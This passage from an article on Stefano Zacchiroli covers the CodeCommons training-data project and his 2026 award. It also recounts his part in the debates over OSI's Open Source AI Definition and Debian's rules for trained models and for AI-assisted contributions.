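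One participant in the exchange wanted authors to opt in instead. Another, a developer who used a permissive licence, insisted that a model's output must credit the authors. Zacchiroli asked whether attaching one enormous file of credits to every answer would be enough, though he called the idea silly and impractical. The developer said it would, since Android device makers already do something similar.

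### CodeCommons and the 2026 award

CodeCommons is Software Heritage's attempt to address several of these problems. The French government is providing €5 million over two years. The project held its kickoff event in Paris on 27 January 2025, though Software Heritage's timeline lists the initiative as starting in November 2024 and launching again in June 2025.

Most groups that train models on public code clean it separately, and few check licences or handle opt-outs properly. CodeCommons would do the work once and share it. Someone building a model could ask for Python code under particular licences, updated in the last two years and without known security flaws, and get the files with a list of their SWHIDs. Authors could choose which kinds of AI project may use their work. The most ambitious part is a tool that would compare a model's output with the archive and report any similar code,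 so that users could credit its authors. Di Cosmo told Gent that it was uncertain how much of this the project could finish with the time and money available.

Zacchiroli has described the aim more modestly, as helping to create "ethical datasets" rather than supplying models. He uses "ethical" to mean, first of all, keeping track of where the code came from. The project was still running in late September 2026, when its members met in Paris, and the schedule Di Cosmo presented in 2024 extends to April 2027.

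On 29 January 2026, Zacchiroli and Di Cosmo received the Special Recognition for Community Impact at the European Open Source Awards in Brussels. Previous winners choose the recipients. Télécom Paris described it as an award to both men, while the European Open Source Academy's *Brussels stages ‘Nobel Prize for open source’ as Europe honours digital pioneers* names Software Heritage as the winner and its founders as accepting the award. The academy praised them for preserving software and building a community around it, and did not mention their work on AI training.

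## Taking part in the dispute over open source AI and training data

OSI worked with activists, academics, civil society groups and companies for about two years to decide what "open source" should mean for an AI system. It released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024. In his March 2025 lecture at Télécom Paris, Zacchiroli said that he had taken part "as an independent academic" and was among the critics of the result.

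### What a developer has to release

The OSAID starts from the four freedoms and then asks what the preferred form of modification is for an AI system. Its answer has three parts:

1. The complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that filtered and processed the data, under licences that OSI has approved.
2. The parameters, meaning the weights and other settings, under "OSI-approved terms".
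3. Data information, which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

For the third part, the developer must describe all the data, including any that cannot be shared, by stating where it came from and how they selected, labelled and processed it. They must also list the public data and the data available from other parties, and say where to get them, even if the supplier charges a fee.

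Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours, using its own patients' scans, a public collection and a set bought from a company. To comply, it would publish its code and weights, link to the public collection, name the company and describe the patients' scans. An outsider could download the public collection and buy the company's set, but would have to replace the hospital's own scans with scans of other patients. The model they trained would therefore be different from the hospital's, though it might work about as well.

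OSI's slides for the *2025 affiliates town hall* describe the requirement more strictly, listing "the actual training dataset" among the things a developer must release, with the footnote "when legally possible". Version 1.0 does not explicitly state that duty.

### Why "data information" divided people

The main argument for OSI's choice is that the law prevents some developers from publishing their training data. Health records and tax information are the usual examples. If the definition required the data, systems trained on such records could never qualify. One participant on OSI's forum also pointed out that the right to train on a work is different from the right to distribute copies of it. According to OSI's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 16 September 2024, the forum also discussed AI researcher Percy Liang's view that releasing a whole dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary.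 He put more weight on detailed code for the data processing.

Critics answered that outsiders can't fully study or rebuild a system without its data. Mo Zhou (2024), a Debian developer who had drafted an unofficial Debian policy on machine learning six years earlier, summed this up as "No data, no trust. No data, no security. No data, no freedom." Zhou's *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* gave the example of a model that starts to deliver advertisements. Anyone can remove a pop-up from ordinary free software by deleting its code and compiling the program again, but if a model's data is secret, only the original developer can trace the cause and train a clean version.

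A critic on OSI's forum wrote that he could rebuild the database program PostgreSQL from source at once if every compiled copy disappeared. He argued that nobody outside Meta could rebuild the weights of Llama, Meta's family of language models, if those were lost.

OSI's argument is strong for the hospital but much weaker for a company that could publish its data and prefers not to. The data information requirement treats the two alike, and Zacchiroli wanted to change that.

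### September 2024: a label with two tiers

A forum participant, quaid, tried to separate these cases in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*. Systems with open data would be labelled "D+", and those without it could be labelled "D-" only if the developer had a legitimate reason outside their control for withholding the data and opened everything else. Developers would certify this themselves by publishing a checklist, and would lose the licence if the checklist turned out to be false.

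Zacchiroli supported the idea as a compromise. He had always wanted to reserve the OSAID name for systems with open data, but thought this was not "politically viable for OSI". He thought two grades would at least give developers a reason to improve. Users could press the maker of a D- system to release its data, and the maker could take credit for moving up. He doubted that anyone could verify the certificates, but didn't think this made them worse than other parts of open source licensing that people take on trust.

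The proposer later withdrew the plan. OSI has no trademark on "open source", so it could not make anyone display the minus sign, and developers would call a D- system "Open Source AI". Developers with legal worries about their data would also be unlikely to say so. He expected nearly everyone else to use an exception meant for a few medical models as an excuse.

This is a serious problem for Zacchiroli's argument, because public pressure works only if people can see the lower grade. A D+ label might still have been worth earning, and the final definition has no equivalent.

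### October 2024: what Meta would have to change

On 26 October, Mo Zhou asked on a Debian mailing list whether Debian should vote on a position of its own. Jonathan Carter, another Debian developer, replied two days later, attacking both OSI and Meta. Meta called Llama 3 open source, but its licence barred people from using the model's output to improve other language models and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The licence also ruled out whole fields of use, such as heavy machinery. Carter accepted that it would fail the OSAID, but thought that it came close to passing and that other companies would exploit the definition.

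Zacchiroli replied on 29 October, and part of his message read like a defence of OSI. He called Llama's licensing terms "horrific" and pointed out that Meta would have to replace them to comply. It would also have to list all the publicly available training data and release its entire training pipeline, the programs that turn the data into a model. He doubted that Meta would ever do this, and said that it was instead lobbying European regulators to adopt its own meaning of "open source AI".

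But in the same message, which Carter quoted in his answer on the Debian list, Zacchiroli also made his clearest statement against the definition. He had "personally fought (and lost)" to make access to training data mandatory. He wrote that the three changes would be good for the world, though not as good as having the whole dataset. He didn't object to criticism of the OSAID but wanted it to be for "the right reasons".

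Carter was not convinced, because he thought the OSAID lacked the Open Source Definition's explicit guarantee of free redistribution, so Meta could go on charging its largest users. Zacchiroli then explained on the Debian list why the rule for weights mentions "terms" instead of "licences". Early drafts had used the same wording for weights and code, until lawyers pointed out that copyright might not cover a table of numbers, in which case there would be nothing to license. Users must still get the four freedoms, whatever the legal position. He agreed that OSI could have written this more clearly. On licensing, his argument seems stronger than Carter's, since a fee for large users would restrict the freedom to use and share the model.

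His doubts about Meta have held up so far. A year later, FOSS Force (2025) quoted Bruce Perens, the Open Source Definition's main author, as saying that most AI vendors had not accepted OSI as an authority, with Meta "the most glaring example". Bradley Kuhn (2024) had predicted this difficulty in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*. OSI argued that it had to move fast to stop companies from taking over the term, but it had no trademark and so could not stop them.

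### March 2025: the life-saving system

Zacchiroli also took part in OSI's workshop on data governance, the rules under which people may collect, share and use data. By the time of his lecture, he was presenting arguments both for and against his own position.

He asked the audience to imagine that the OSAID did require open data, and that a country allowed only free software in its public sector, and therefore only AI systems that met the definition. He considered both rules good. But if someone then built a system that reliably saved lives but was trained on data that wasn't open, the country couldn't use it.

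He offered the thought experiment only as evidence that the choice is ethically difficult, and in his view it is "no proof that OSAID should not be stricter". That caution seems right, because the harm comes from combining the strict definition with the country's purchasing rules. The country could keep the definition and make an exception in those rules for systems that save lives. The thought experiment is therefore at least as much a warning to governments about turning a definition into law as an argument about the definition.

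Zacchiroli mentioned another option, which is to measure degrees of openness instead of giving a single yes or no. The Model Openness Framework, published in 2024, has three classes. The lowest, "Open Model", consists mainly of the weights and documentation. "Open Tooling Model" adds the code, and "Open Science Model" adds the datasets. The life-saving system could then get credit for what its developer had released, but it would not count as fully open. OSI had decided against such grades.

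He said of the openness of popular AI systems, "It sucks." Many models that their developers called open came with only weights, under non-free licences. Complete training pipelines were rare but becoming more common, and complete datasets were very rare. A stricter OSAID would therefore have excluded almost every well-known model of the time.

### Debian's 2025 proposal

Debian had to decide for itself which models may enter the main part of its archive. In October 2024 Zacchiroli argued on the Debian list that this decision fell to the team that accepts new packages, since it already judges their licences. In January 2025 he welcomed the idea of an official position. He wrote to the list that many people assumed the unofficial policy was binding, and that he wanted to know what the archive team thought.

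He also wanted to keep large language models out of the discussion. He wrote on the Debian list in February that Debian couldn't distribute even a completely free one, because its preferred form of modification includes a dataset that is far too big. He suggested considering smaller models and models that classify things instead of generating text. geofft (2025), in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, quotes him asking whether Debian should put these models' datasets into its source packages, give them their own packages or hosting service, or just point to outside hosts.

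Mo Zhou formally proposed a general resolution on 21 April 2025. Under it, a model released without its original training data or training program would not comply with the DFSG, even if its licence did, and could not go into Debian's main section. The proposal left open whether the model could go into the non-free section. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) page lists eight members who seconded the proposal, and Zacchiroli is not one of them.

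#### The backgammon program

Zacchiroli had already tested how such a rule would work on GNU Backgammon (gnubg), a game in Debian whose playing strength comes from trained weights. He reported to the Debian list that he had obtained both the training program and the data, but only after asking on the game's mailing list and receiving some of the links privately. The program was under a free licence. The data had no licence, though it was probably not copyrightable. He couldn't rerun the training, and the first obstacle was that everything was written in Python 2, which is obsolete. His "gut feeling" was that gnubg might be able to stay in main if someone did a lot of work to rebuild the weights at least once.

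Russ Allbery, who had once maintained the gnubg package, liked the simplicity of the strict rule, which would treat weights as compiled output and training data as source code, with no exceptions. But he raised four practical problems on the Debian mailing list. The data is often huge and interests almost nobody. Rebuilding a model can take more computing power than Debian wants to use, and without a rebuild nobody knows whether the data is what the model was trained on. Training usually involves some randomness, so even the right data may not produce the same weights. And the original developers may have thrown the data away.

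Zacchiroli added a fifth on the Debian list. Debian normally approves licences, so one decision covers every program under a given licence. Data that has no licence because copyright doesn't apply would need a separate decision each time, which he said "scales much less".

#### Whether exclusion would help users

In early May, Zacchiroli described on the Debian list how he expected the proposal to affect users. He thought it was quite likely to win, and that maintainers would then either give up their packages or change the programs to download the missing models on first use. Users would end up with the same models, but without Debian's security and network of mirrors. Maintainers would have more work, and people who only wanted to fine-tune a model (train it a little further from its existing weights) could no longer get everything they needed from Debian.

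Allbery had already answered part of this by arguing that users could get non-free models from plenty of other places, so Debian had no need to host them. Zacchiroli did not dispute that leaving them out would make Debian's members feel better, but he couldn't see how it would give users more freedom. His forecast of what maintainers would do was a guess, but a plausible one, since Debian already had pre-trained models in main whose training data was apparently not free.

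He also questioned whether Debian applied its source rule evenly. The project accepted images and PDF files that people can edit with free tools, even though their creators had probably made them in programs such as Photoshop. He told the Debian list that he wasn't sure anyone consistently checked for the originals.

#### How the proposal ended

The proposal never reached a vote. On 5 May Mo Zhou still considered it mature but thought the rival proposals were not. By 8 May he had decided against a vote, and in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) he wrote that the community was "underprepared" and that a vote would give a less convincing result. Allbery agreed with the decision. Hartman withdrew a competing text the same day in *Withdrawing my option* (2025). It did not have enough seconds, but he wanted to make an accidental vote less likely.

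#### What counts as source code

The argument continued after the withdrawal. Aigars Mahinovs (2025) had suggested that Debian could endorse the OSAID, and had also drafted an alternative under which the training data would not be source code. In his view, the real source is the pipeline that gathers and processes the data, and the data is a by-product of running it. He compared editing the data by hand to editing the output of Bison, a tool that generates program code from a grammar, instead of changing the grammar.

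On the Debian list, Zacchiroli said he would accept, for example, a pipeline that downloads a public crawl of the web. The crawl takes up 99 TiB compressed and 468 TiB unpacked. Anyone could fetch it, but Debian could not reasonably distribute it. He would have rejected a pipeline that depended on a dataset costing about a thousand a month.

Zacchiroli was "sympathetic" to this general stance but told Mahinovs on the Debian list that he was pushing it too far. He agreed that most changes to big models start from the weights, but said the "most general" way of modifying a model requires the full dataset and the pipeline, because some changes are impossible from the weights alone. Few people could afford to retrain a big model, and Debian could not. He still thought Debian should recognise that having the data is better, and then debate how much of it to require for main.

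When Mahinovs explained that he cared mostly about where the data was hosted, Zacchiroli agreed that the location mattered less than whether users could get the data somewhere. But he asked on the Debian list what would happen to a package in main if the data disappeared from an outside host. Zacchiroli, who co-founded the Software Heritage archive, wrote that even archives can fail or have to delete things.

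In another message to the Debian list, he suggested why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. The DFSG requires "source code", while the term "preferred form of modification" comes from the GPL. Debian treats the two as the same, but a model may be the first case with several source codes: the weights for someone who fine-tunes it, and the data for someone who retrains it. He did not claim to know whether Debian should change its rules as a result.

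Allbery, by contrast, had become firmer. In a long message to the Debian list, he wrote that none of the arguments for treating weights as source had convinced him. He argued that source code should also let people see how something was made, which weights don't. He was particularly worried about tampering. A company could train a model to praise its own products, and finding this would be hard with the training data and much harder without it. That is a good reply to Zacchiroli's point about security, since users could download a model safely from Debian and still not know whether the model itself was safe.

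Allbery's other reason was consent. He thought developers should ask artists before training generative models on their work, and he called opt-out systems "a public relations campaign for ignoring consent". Software Heritage's conditions for language models rely on opting out. However, Allbery did not think most software deserved the same protection as art, because it is more functional than expressive, so his objection applies less clearly to an archive of code.

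### The August 2026 vote on AI-assisted contributions

In 2026, Debian's members voted on whether contributors may use language models in their work for Debian. The result did not settle the separate question of which models may enter main.

In February, Lucas Nussbaum, Zacchiroli's successor as project leader, circulated a draft that would allow AI-assisted contributions under certain conditions. Zacchiroli agreed with other members that it was "too soon" for a general resolution, but he sent comments to the Debian list. The draft asked contributors to check the AI tool's output for other people's copyrighted material. He thought nobody would do this every time and that vetting the tools, some of which can detect copied code automatically, was more realistic. He recommended the Linux kernel's guidelines, which require the resulting code to have a compatible licence but don't prescribe a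 check at each use.

The final version, Proposal B, still asked contributors to verify that they had the right to submit any such material, and to disclose when a tool had produced or substantially assisted a significant part of their work. Zacchiroli seconded it. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) page lists eight proposals, ranging from a ban written into Debian's Social Contract to Proposal E, which neither endorsed nor prohibited AI tools and only encouraged disclosure. Both B and E held contributors responsible for whatever they submitted.

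Voting ran from 15 to 28 August. Proposal E won, beating Proposal B by 203 votes to 148, while B beat each of the others. Debian (2026) counted 425 votes, so 74 voters expressed no preference between E and B. The ban needed a three-to-one majority over "None of the above" but lost to it by 257 votes to 144.

Zacchiroli's support for putting Proposal B on the ballot does not show how he ranked it. The vote was secret (Hertzog, 2026, *Debian’s General Resolution on AI and LLM*), and members could second more than one proposal. Nussbaum, for example, wrote Proposal B and also seconded Proposal E.
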